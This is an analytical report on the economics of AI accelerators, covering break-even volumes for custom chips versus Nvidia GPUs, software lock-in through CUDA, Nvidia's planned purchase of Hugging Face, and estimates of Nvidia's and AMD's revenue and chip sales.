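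The rule leaves out the cost of servers, networks and power supplies. A company with slower chips needs more of this equipment because it needs more chips. If each chip's share costs $5,000, a merchant chip costs $40,000 installed and the 1.5 custom chips that replace it cost $25,500, which raises the break-even volume to about 69,000. If r is 2.5, the custom chips cost $42,500, so the company loses money on every merchant chip it replaces.

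### Estimates of the four numbers

The illustrative prices are close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200 in a rack-scale system, and $38,000 to $49,000 for each later B300. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had sold four million of its older Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, an average of about $25,000 each.

By the same estimates, Google pays about $12,000 (range $9,800 to $14,700) for each seventh-generation TPU. Broadcom, the design partner that turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from TSMC, spends about $5,000 to make one. C is therefore the price a designer pays its partner, which can be more than twice the manufacturing cost. Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and pays a smaller share to outside partners. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000 for each of its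 Trainium2 chips.

Estimates of F vary much more. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a Reuters report from February 2025, puts one version of an ambitious AI chip at $500 million, and possibly twice that with the necessary software and peripherals. Most other published figures come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which estimates costs by manufacturing process. Processes are named in nanometres, and a lower number means a newer process with smaller transistors. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives the IBS estimates for 7, 5 and 3 nanometres, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the 2-nanometre estimate.

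The IBS figures are probably too high for most companies. ETNews notes that they are maximum costs. According to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, the 2-nanometre figure assumes the company has no earlier designs to reuse. Semiconductor Engineering points out that if a 2018 IBS estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip had been right, only two or three such chips would be in production. SemiAnalysis has worked with start-ups that designed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software. The last column below shows how many merchant chips a company would have to replace to recover each sum, at the illustrative saving of $17,000 per chip.

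| Source | Kind of chip | Design cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 7 nm, by start-ups | $50–75 million | 2,900–4,400 |
| IBS | 7 nm | $217 million | 12,800 |
| IBS | 5 nm | $416 million | 24,500 |
| IBS | 3 nm | up to $590 million | 34,700 |
| IBS | 2 nm | $725 million | 42,600 |
| Reuters | large AI chip | $500 million to $1 billion | 29,400–58,800 |

Even the highest figure is small for the largest buyers. Epoch AI counts 1.5 Trainium2 chips as equal to one H100, based on their peak speeds. At $4,000 per chip, 1.5 Trainium2 chips cost $6,000, while an H100 sells for about $25,000, so Amazon would recover $1 billion after replacing about 53,000 H100s. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, enough to replace about 930,000 H100s. The newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so replacing one takes 3.75 Trainium2 chips,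 which cost $15,000, less than half the B200's price.

These calculations use peak 8-bit speed, the measure that most favors a cheap chip. On Epoch AI's index of inference for AI agents, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. If a custom chip had two-thirds of an H100's capacity on that index too, replacing one GB300 would take about 37 of them and cost about $150,000. Trainium2 probably does better, since Amazon also links many chips together, but a designer who estimates r from peak speed alone could badly misjudge the project.

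OpenAI's own forecast was more modest. The company expected its chip programme with Broadcom to cut hardware costs by 20 to 30%, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Decoder. OpenAI typically budgets about $35 billion for the chips in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, so it would save $7 billion to $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the savings on the first 150 megawatts would cover a design cost of $1 billion.

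### Why Nvidia's margin invites competitors

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. A seller with a 75% margin charges four times what the product costs to make. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin on TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%, so Google pays about 2.5 times the cost.

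Suppose an Nvidia chip and a custom chip are equally fast and each cost $6,400 to make, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the B200. With a 75% margin the Nvidia chip sells for $25,600, and with a 60% margin the custom chip costs its designer $16,000. The designer saves $9,600 per chip, entirely because of the lower margin. If Nvidia accepted a 50% margin, its chip would sell for $12,800, less than the custom chip, which could then never pay for itself.

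Such a cut would have cost Nvidia about $43 billion in the October quarter. It took in $115.8 billion and spent about $29 billion to make what it sold. At a 60% margin, the same goods would have brought in about $73 billion. These figures cover the whole company, including networking and gaming, but data centres provide most of its revenue. Nvidia hasn't needed to make the cut so far. Its margin fell from 75.5% to 71.3% in the financial year that ended in January 2026, but then recovered while Google and Amazon were expanding their own chip programmes.

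The companies that need the most chips have the most reason to design their own. Under the break-even rule, designing a chip becomes cheaper than buying a merchant chip once the merchant price exceeds r × C + F / N. With the illustrative figures, that threshold is $118,000 for a company that needs 10,000 chips, $28,000 for one that needs 100,000 and $19,000 for one that needs a million. At a price of $35,000, buying is therefore much cheaper for the smallest of these companies, while a hyperscaler that needs 100,000 chips or more has a strong reason to hire chip designers.

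A custom chip can be worth having even if its designer makes too few to break even. According to the Reuters report, people at OpenAI saw their chip partly as a way to get better terms from other suppliers. If a company buys 500,000 merchant chips at $35,000 each and gets 5% off by threatening to use its own chip, it saves $875 million, nearly all of the illustrative design cost. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also lists more computing capacity as one of OpenAI's motives, which matters when Nvidia cannot meet demand.

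### The delay between design and use

A company has to choose a design years before it can use the chip in quantity. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, a high-performance chip usually takes two to three years to go from concept to tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Reuters reported that a tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars and that producing a chip from it takes about six months. If the chip doesn't work, the designers have to find the fault and repeat the tape-out.

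OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, unusually quickly. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and that the company's own AI models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. Reuters described a nearly finished design in February 2025, so the nine months probably leave out some earlier work. OpenAI planned to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production in late 2027. On that schedule, even this fast project will take more than three years from the first hire to large-scale use.

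Merchant chips improve in the meantime, which raises r. The revised version of Jalapeño peaks at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, a third more than Nvidia's B200, the leading chip when the project was under way. But it takes 2.6 Jalapeños to match a Rubin GPU's peak. OpenAI reduced this disadvantage by concentrating on memory. Jalapeño has 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth, so 1.25 of them match a Rubin in decode, when memory bandwidth is the main limit.

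Rubin also costs more. Shan and colleagues found that the two chips produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño matched them without it. However, OpenAI supplied the figures, and the SemiAnalysis team watched only some of the runs in the lab. The tests used single requests with long prompts, which are much easier to tune for than an AI agent's long exchanges. Nvidia's software for Rubin was also still immature.

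A change in the models is harder to recover from. Shan and colleagues describe a shift from models that answer from knowledge to models that reason at length, and then to agents. Each shift changed the balance between reading prompts (prefill) and writing output (decode), so a company that had bought a fixed mix of prefill and decode chips at the start would have ended up with the wrong mix. OpenAI avoided this by using one kind of chip for both tasks. Jalapeño's matrix units also handle small grids well, so its speed depends less on a model's exact dimensions.

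The risk can go into the break-even rule. If there is a probability q that models change so much that the company abandons the chip before ordering it in volume, it loses F and saves nothing. On average the project pays when:

```
N > F / ((1 − q) × (P − r × C))
```

The illustrative break-even volume rises from 59,000 to about 84,000 when q is 30%, and to about 147,000 when q is 60%. A chip that runs only one kind of model, such as Etched's, needs a much lower r to make up for its higher q. Engineering failures also raise q. Reuters reported in 2025 that Microsoft and Meta had struggled for years to produce satisfactory chips, and Shan and colleagues cite both companies as proof that a low price is not enough.

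AI tools may lower both F and the delay. In the IBS estimate for a 2-nanometre chip, software accounts for $314 million and verification (checking the design for errors) for $154 million, together about 65% of the total. OpenAI used its models for both. But this is one project by a company with a very capable in-house coding model, so other companies may not be able to work as fast.

### Does specialisation leave other users behind?

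Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that when many companies make this kind of choice, they harm everyone who still depends on ordinary processors. For decades, they write, better CPUs attracted more users, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. Few companies specialised because a general chip would soon catch up. If a specialised chip is ten times as fast and general chips improve by 50% a year, its lead lasts less than six years. If general chips improve by 10% a year, it lasts 24 years. So as progress in CPUs slowed, specialisation paid off at lower volumes.

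Each large user who switches from CPUs to specialised chips takes away money that would have improved CPUs, which makes switching more attractive for the next one. Thompson and Spanuth expect specialised chips to help with work that is regular, parallel and tolerant of low precision. They expect users to fall behind if their programs gain little from a specialised chip, their market is too small to pay for one, or they cannot coordinate their demand.

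Scientific simulation looks like an example, because Nvidia has neglected 64-bit arithmetic to give AI buyers what they pay for.

The argument is weaker when it claims that specialisation reduces the money for improving CPUs. TSMC makes CPUs and AI accelerators on the same families of processes, so revenue from AI chips also pays for transistors that CPU designers can use. AI companies also buy a lot of CPUs for their GPU racks and for the tools that agents use. The GPU has arguably become a second general-purpose platform, with games, simulation and AI all running on CUDA. OpenAI showed SemiAnalysis that even Jalapeño can run a fluid simulation and the 1993 game Doom. CPU progress has slowed, as Thompson and Spanuth describe, but specialisation may be mostly a response to the slowdown and only partly a cause.

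### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until gaming cards happened to suit them.

Hooker thinks specialised chips will make it harder to notice ideas that fail because they don't suit the hardware. One of her examples is capsule networks, an image-recognition design with steps that run poorly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher who tries such a design today competes with models that use nearly all of a chip's arithmetic units. If the new design runs slowly, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the chip is the cause. A company that owns 88,000 chips built for transformers also has a financial reason to keep using transformers.

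One reply is that suiting the hardware is often a real merit in a model design. Moving data takes more time and energy than arithmetic on any chip that engineers know how to make, so a model that does a lot of parallel arithmetic on each piece of data would probably have an advantage on most hardware. This is a good argument for preferring matrix multiplication, but not for finer details, such as grid sizes that happen to fit a particular chip.

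Chip makers also adapt to successful ideas, as Nvidia did when it sped up the exponentials that attention needs. But that helps an idea only after it has succeeded, which is Hooker's complaint. A better answer is that trying an unusual idea may now take less work. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no Jalapeño code for multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving form of attention in DeepSeek's models, until it ran one of those models as a test. Its coding system, Codex, then wrote working code without help from OpenAI's specialists. DeepSeek's models are still transformers, though, so this is weak evidence of how well such tools would handle a completely different kind of model.

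### What CUDA provides and what a move requires

The cost of software affects the decision in the same way as F, because a company that moves its work to another chip pays for new software once, however many chips it uses. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, through libraries of code that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of GPU. A developer writes one line to multiply two grids of numbers, and the library picks a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, to suit the size of the grids and the model of chip.

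| Job | Nvidia library | What a move requires |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying grids | cuBLAS | Kernels that cut the grids to fit the new chip's matrix units |
| Other neural network steps | cuDNN | A replacement for each step the model uses |
| Exchanging data between GPUs | NCCL | Routes that suit the new chip's network |
| Serving language models | TensorRT-LLM | Another serving program |

Rival chip makers offer their own versions of these libraries, so a developer who uses only common operations may have little to rewrite. Companies that have written their own CUDA kernels for speed have to rewrite them for the new chip. On Jalapeño, some of these kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

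The developer then has to check that the model still gives good answers, because chips round numbers at different points. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips divide long sums among their arithmetic units in different ways, so the same model can give slightly different results on each. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found up to 9% variation in accuracy, tied partly to the hardware. It also cites a test in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored between roughly 0% and 85% on the same science questions depending on which company was running it. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Faulty settings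 probably account for much of it, and a developer who changes chips has to rule them out.

### How PyTorch, JAX and vLLM lower the barrier

PyTorch, which began at Facebook, lets researchers describe a model in Python without specifying which chip will run it. Each chip maker supplies a backend, the layer that translates PyTorch's operations into kernels for its hardware. JAX, from Google, records a program's operations and passes them to the XLA compiler, which produces code for TPUs, GPUs or CPUs. XLA can merge several steps into one, so a chip maker doesn't have to write a kernel for every combination by hand. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, handles batches and KV caches itself and has versions for several makers' chips, so many companies that run open models never write CUDA code.

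A company that buys another merchant chip, such as one from AMD, has no design cost but still has to pay for the move. As an illustration, if the move costs $20 million and saves $5,000 per chip, the company breaks even at 4,000 chips. If PyTorch and vLLM cut the cost of the move to $2 million, it breaks even at 400. Common software therefore makes the biggest difference to medium-sized buyers, who could never afford to design a chip.

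The frameworks don't remove the barrier entirely. Researchers tend to write new techniques for Nvidia GPUs first, and code that runs on another chip may still run slowly. OpenAI says each new model family needs new kernels on Jalapeño. It hadn't planned for three open models, but with Codex it got them running at high performance within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts.

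Shan and colleagues conclude that "the CUDA moat is potentially dead". That is plausible for a frontier lab, which runs a few models on huge numbers of chips and has the resources to tune each model. It is much less plausible for a university group that depends on hundreds of CUDA programs written by other people and cannot buy a Jalapeño.

### Counts of the hardware that developers name

Ríos and colleagues looked for signs of the chips behind the 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models. Their software searched each model's description page, paper and code repository for words such as "Trainium" or "CUDA" and passed unclear cases to a language model. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. Nvidia therefore appears in at least two-thirds of the models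 that had any sign of a chip.

The method could overcount Nvidia. Many description pages include sample code that runs the finished model on a "cuda" device, which doesn't show which chips the developer trained it on. PyTorch also uses the name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs. The audit counts models, not computing power, so a small model trained for an hour counts as much as one that used thousands of chips for months.

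Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in AI research papers. Based on counts up to 1 June, it projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which 44,715, or about 91%, are of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Projected mentions, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 9,823 | +111% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 6,557 | +9% |
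| Apple | 998 | +35% |
| Nvidia Blackwell data-centre GPUs | 902 | 4.5 times as many |
| AMD | 472 | +88% |
| Groq | 264 | +49% |
| Cerebras | 242 | +8% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 213 | +56% |

Papers mention the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, about seven times as often as all Blackwell data-centre GPUs combined. Many researchers still use hardware sold for games, as the AlexNet team did.

Neither count covers much frontier work, because the leading labs don't publish how they train their best models, and papers that use a model through a company's online service usually don't name the chip it runs on. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have public links to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium but don't disclose which chips trained which model. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in the Compute Index, even though Google trains its own models on them.

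Of the 26 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI has publicly contracted for, Air Street Press counts 10 of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD chips and 10 of custom chips from Broadcom. Nvidia's share of these contracts is 38%, compared with 91% of mentions in papers. Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and Nvidia is still OpenAI's fastest way to get more. The two shares also differ because OpenAI is far above any estimate of the break-even volume, while nearly all researchers who publish papers are far below it.

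### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where those smaller users find their models. Huang (2026) announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. EconoTimes reported on 4 December, in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), that the sale had not closed and still needed approval from regulators. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees.

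*Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) presents the deal as a bet on open-source AI at a time when Nvidia's largest customers are becoming competitors. The break-even rule supports that reading, because companies that download an open model and run it on a few hundred GPUs use too few chips to justify designing their own. The more of these companies there are, the less Nvidia depends on hyperscalers that can design their own.

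Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. Hugging Face maintains widely used software for running models, and its staff decide which chips that software supports first and which settings it uses by default. If a new model ran well on Nvidia GPUs on its first day and on AMD chips a month later, many users would never try AMD. Nvidia would also have extensive data on which models and chips developers use, and it would own the company that employs several people behind the audit.

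The US Justice Department is looking at similar questions. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

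Users would have some protection even without the regulators. Much of Hugging Face's software is open source, so AMD or anyone else could copy it and maintain a separate version. Developers can also publish their model files on another site. That would take time and money, and the new site would have to attract the 18 million users. The purchase changes little for companies the size of Google or OpenAI, since they write their own software and don't need Hugging Face to run their models.

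## How far AI chip sales have outgrown gaming

In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia's gaming revenue was about eight times its data-centre revenue. Ten years later, its data-centre revenue was twelve times its gaming revenue. Gaming revenue had grown nearly sixfold and data-centre revenue about 570-fold.

### Nvidia's revenue since fiscal 2016

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year it ends in, so fiscal 2026 ran from late January 2025 to 25 January 2026. Nvidia (2026) published that year's figures in February, and figures for earlier years come from its annual reports. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

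| Fiscal year | Data centre | Gaming | Data-centre dollars per gaming dollar | Gaming's share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 2017 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 59% |
| 2018 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 57% |
| 2019 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 46% |
| **2023: data centre passes gaming** | 15.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 34% |
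| 2024 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 17% |
| 2025 | 115.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9% |
| 2026 | 193.7 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7% |

Data-centre revenue had briefly passed gaming once before, in the quarter to July 2020, by $1.75 billion to $1.65 billion. About 30% of the data-centre revenue came from Mellanox, a networking equipment maker Nvidia had just bought, and without it gaming would still have been ahead.

Gaming revenue fell 27% in fiscal 2023, after the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners had raised demand for graphics cards for two years. The fall made the shift to data centres look sharper, but data-centre revenue would have overtaken gaming revenue even if gaming had stayed at its fiscal 2022 level. OpenAI released ChatGPT late in fiscal 2023, and data-centre revenue more than tripled in fiscal 2024.

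Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue has shrunk even in years when gaming sales rose. In fiscal 2026 gaming revenue grew 41% to a record, but its share of the total fell from 8.7% to 7.4%. Data-centre revenue grew 68% from a base ten times as large. That added $78.5 billion, nearly five times Nvidia's total gaming revenue for the year.

Nvidia counts sales of GeForce products as gaming revenue, whoever buys them. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining had lifted its gaming sales in fiscal 2018. Some of today's gaming revenue comes from people who run AI models on GeForce cards, but Nvidia does not publish how much.

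### Gaming becomes part of "Edge Computing"

Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in May 2026, with its results for the quarter to 26 April. It now divides its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing, which it says better reflects what drives its growth. Edge Computing combines gaming with workstation cards, chips for cars and robots, and a small amount of sales to computer makers.

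At the same time, Nvidia began splitting data-centre revenue into Hyperscale and ACIE. Hyperscale covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, according to Jon Peddie Research, while ACIE covers smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Hyperscale brought in $38 billion in the first quarter under the new scheme, about half of data-centre revenue, as MarketBeat (2026) reported from Nvidia's call with analysts. Because the split is by customer, it does not show how much Nvidia earns from training chips and how much from inference.

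The change makes gaming revenue easy to misread. Nvidia reported $3.7 billion from gaming in the quarter to January 2026 and $8.2 billion from Edge Computing, which covers everything outside the data-centre business, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A reader who took the second figure for gaming would think gaming had more than doubled. Data-centre revenue was 12 times gaming revenue in fiscal 2026 and 13 times Edge Computing revenue in the October quarter, so a reader who compared those ratios would think the gap between data-centre and gaming revenue had barely widened.

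Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) avoids the problem by adding up the four old non-data-centre lines for every earlier quarter. Nvidia had published eight quarters in both formats, and in all of them the four lines added up to the new Edge Computing line. On that basis, $193.7 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in fiscal 2026 came from data centres and $22.2 billion from everything else, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The ratio had reached about 13 to 1 by the October quarter.

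| Quarter ending | Data centre | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 9 to 1 |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 11 to 1 |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 12 to 1 |
| July 2026 | about $89 billion | about $7 billion | 12 to 1 |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 13 to 1 |

Revenue outside data centres rose by about 40% over that year, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much of the increase came from gaming. PCGamesN complained in *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* that the growth could have come from any part of the new division. Workstation cards are a strong candidate, since their revenue rose 159% from a year earlier to $1.3 billion in the last quarter that Nvidia reported it separately.

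Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue has certainly fallen since fiscal 2026, but its sales may have risen or fallen. Even if all of Edge Computing were gaming, it would make up only 7.1% of Nvidia's October revenue, less than gaming's share that year. If gaming revenue had stayed at $3.7 billion, Edge Computing's other lines would have had to grow from $2.1 billion to $4.5 billion by October. If those lines had stayed flat, gaming would have reached $6.1 billion, and if they had grown beyond $4.5 billion, gaming would have shrunk.

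PCGamesN found the RTX 5090 selling for over $4,000, twice its launch price. Nvidia's accounts no longer show whether gaming sales rise or fall during a shortage like that.

### What data-centre revenue includes besides chips

Data-centre revenue overstates sales of AI chips, because it includes the cables, switches and network cards that connect them. Nvidia reports computing and networking revenue separately, and Epoch AI uses only the computing revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold. The April 2026 figures below come from MarketBeat.

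| Period | Computing | Networking | Networking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $11.3 billion | $3.7 billion | 25% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $38.9 billion | $8.6 billion | 18% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $102.3 billion | $13.0 billion | 11% |
| First nine months of fiscal 2026 | $111.0 billion | $20.4 billion | 16% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $60 billion | $15 billion | 20% |

Networking's share of data-centre revenue fell while buyers were rushing to get GPUs, then rose when Nvidia began selling its 72-GPU racks. In the April quarter, networking revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, while computing revenue grew 77%. Some of the recent growth in data-centre revenue therefore comes from Nvidia selling more of the equipment around each chip.

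The computing line also includes CPUs, complete servers, software and cloud rentals. Epoch AI treats software and rentals as minor, at about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Server revenue is harder to separate. One estimate put the price of a server with eight H100s 38% above the price of the GPUs alone, but other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most servers. In 2023, parts other than GPUs probably made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

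Subtracting a quarter of the fiscal 2026 figure, a generous allowance for networking and other parts, lowers its ratio to gaming from 12:1 to about 9:1. The gaming figure also understates what gamers pay, because Nvidia mostly sells GPUs to companies that build and sell the finished cards. The gap remains large after both adjustments.

### AMD's AI and gaming sales

AMD's data-centre revenue is a worse guide to AI sales than Nvidia's, because it includes AMD's large server CPU business. That revenue was $12.6 billion in 2024, and the company attributed more than $5 billion of it to its Instinct AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 480,000 of these chips that year, worth $5.2 billion. Its estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 total another 313,000 chips, worth $4.7 billion.

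AMD's gaming revenue covers Radeon cards and the chips it designs for Sony's and Microsoft's consoles. It fell from $6.2 billion in 2023 to $2.6 billion in 2024, mainly because the console makers bought fewer chips, then recovered to $3.9 billion in 2025. AMD's AI chips brought in about twice as much as gaming in 2024 and about one and a half times as much in the first nine months of 2025, $4.7 billion against $3.1 billion.

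AMD's AI sales passed its gaming sales in a year when gaming sales collapsed, and the ratio has since moved back towards gaming. The shift at AMD has been much smaller than at Nvidia.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Epoch AI also estimates how many AI chips each large designer has sold. Its quarterly estimates cover Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024. They total about 20.7 million chips through late 2025, with Nvidia's GPUs accounting for over 60% of the computing capacity. At full power, all the chips together would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers around them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

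The number of chips has grown much more slowly than the revenue. Nvidia shipped about 1.03 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, slightly fewer than the 1.07 million it shipped a year earlier, but the 2025 chips had almost three times the combined computing capacity. Most of them were Blackwell GPUs, while about a quarter of the chips a year earlier were the much slower H20s. Across all the designers, the number of chips rose 20% and their combined capacity rose to 2.9 times its earlier level.

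Nvidia probably still sells more gaming chips than AI chips. If all $16.0 billion of its fiscal 2026 gaming revenue had come from RTX 5090s at the launch price of $1,999, it would have sold 8 million of them, compared with roughly 4 million AI chips at the pace of 2025. Most GeForce cards cost far less, so the real number of gaming chips must be considerably higher. AI revenue is larger because each AI chip sells for much more. At Epoch AI's average prices, a Blackwell data-centre GPU costs about 20 times as much as the most expensive GeForce card did at launch.

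### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips treats a weak one and a powerful one alike, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by peak dense 8-bit speed:

```
H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed
                                      / H100's peak 8-bit speed)
```

An H100 can do at most about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so a million chips that each do 5 quadrillion count as 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares chips on 8-bit operations because the main labs now use 8-bit numbers widely for training and inference. The 20.7 million chips convert to about 18.1 million H100-equivalents.

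| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 0.42 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 8.8 |

This report calculates the values for the RTX 5090 and Rubin from Nvidia's speed figures because Epoch AI's sales data don't cover gaming cards and, up to late 2025, didn't cover Rubin.

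The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which Epoch AI's inference index takes into account. The H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100 in this unit, although it can generate an answer for a single user about as quickly.

Peak speed is a reasonable measure for comparing data-centre chips of the same period, but a poor one for comparing them with gaming cards. By that measure, the 8 million RTX 5090s in the example above would amount to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly a third of the AI capacity that Epoch AI counts for 2025. But the cards would sit in millions of separate computers, so nobody could train a large model on them.

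### How uncertain the estimates are

Most chip designers don't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it uses the company's comments to split computing revenue between chips, then divides by estimated prices. Most of its 90% ranges for a single chip and quarter run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate is 541,000 chips and the range is 461,000 to 638,000. For Google's newest TPU, which had only just begun to ship, the estimate is 51,000 and the range is 24,000 to 78,000.

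Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, which have no ranges. It warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally. The ranges can't simply be added to get a range for the total. Separate errors partly cancel, but a 10% error in the H100 price would shift the estimates for every quarter of H100 sales in the same direction.

Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, so the Blackwell figure is 3 million by the usual count. Epoch AI's method, which estimates shipments from revenue, gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The totals differ by only about 2%, but the method undercounts Blackwells by 15%. Since each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, using Huang's figures would add nearly 0.9 million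 H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total, which is a small error for an estimate based on revenue.

The totals count all chips delivered, some of which may wait months for a data centre to be ready. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, but it expects this to make little difference because more than 60% of the capacity sold since 2022 was sold in 2025.

### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

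Estimates of how fast AI computing capacity is growing range from 2.3x to 6x per year. Separating quarterly sales from the stock (everything sold so far) removes much of the disagreement.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | from 2019, in an older estimate | 2.3 times |
| Quarterly sales, all designers | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3 times (range 2.7 to 4.1) |
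| Quarterly sales, all designers | 2023 | about 6 times |
| Quarterly sales, all designers | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 times |
| Stock, all designers | year to September 2025 | 3.3 times |

The 3.3 in the second row comes from a trend the researchers fitted to the capacity sold in each quarter, although Epoch AI's page presents it as growth in total available capacity. Total capacity happened to grow at the same rate in the year to September 2025, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million H100-equivalents, while quarterly sales grew 2.9 times, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million.

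The stock of chips can grow faster than annual sales in its early years. If a company sells 1 unit in its first year and its sales multiply by 2.5 each year, it sells 2.5 units in the second year and 6.25 in the third. The stock goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75, so it multiplies by 3.5 and then by 2.8. That growth rate falls towards 2.5 as the first year's sales become a smaller share of the total. The stock also keeps growing when sales are flat. If the designers had kept selling 3.9 million H100-equivalents a quarter after September 2025, the stock would still have nearly doubled within a year.

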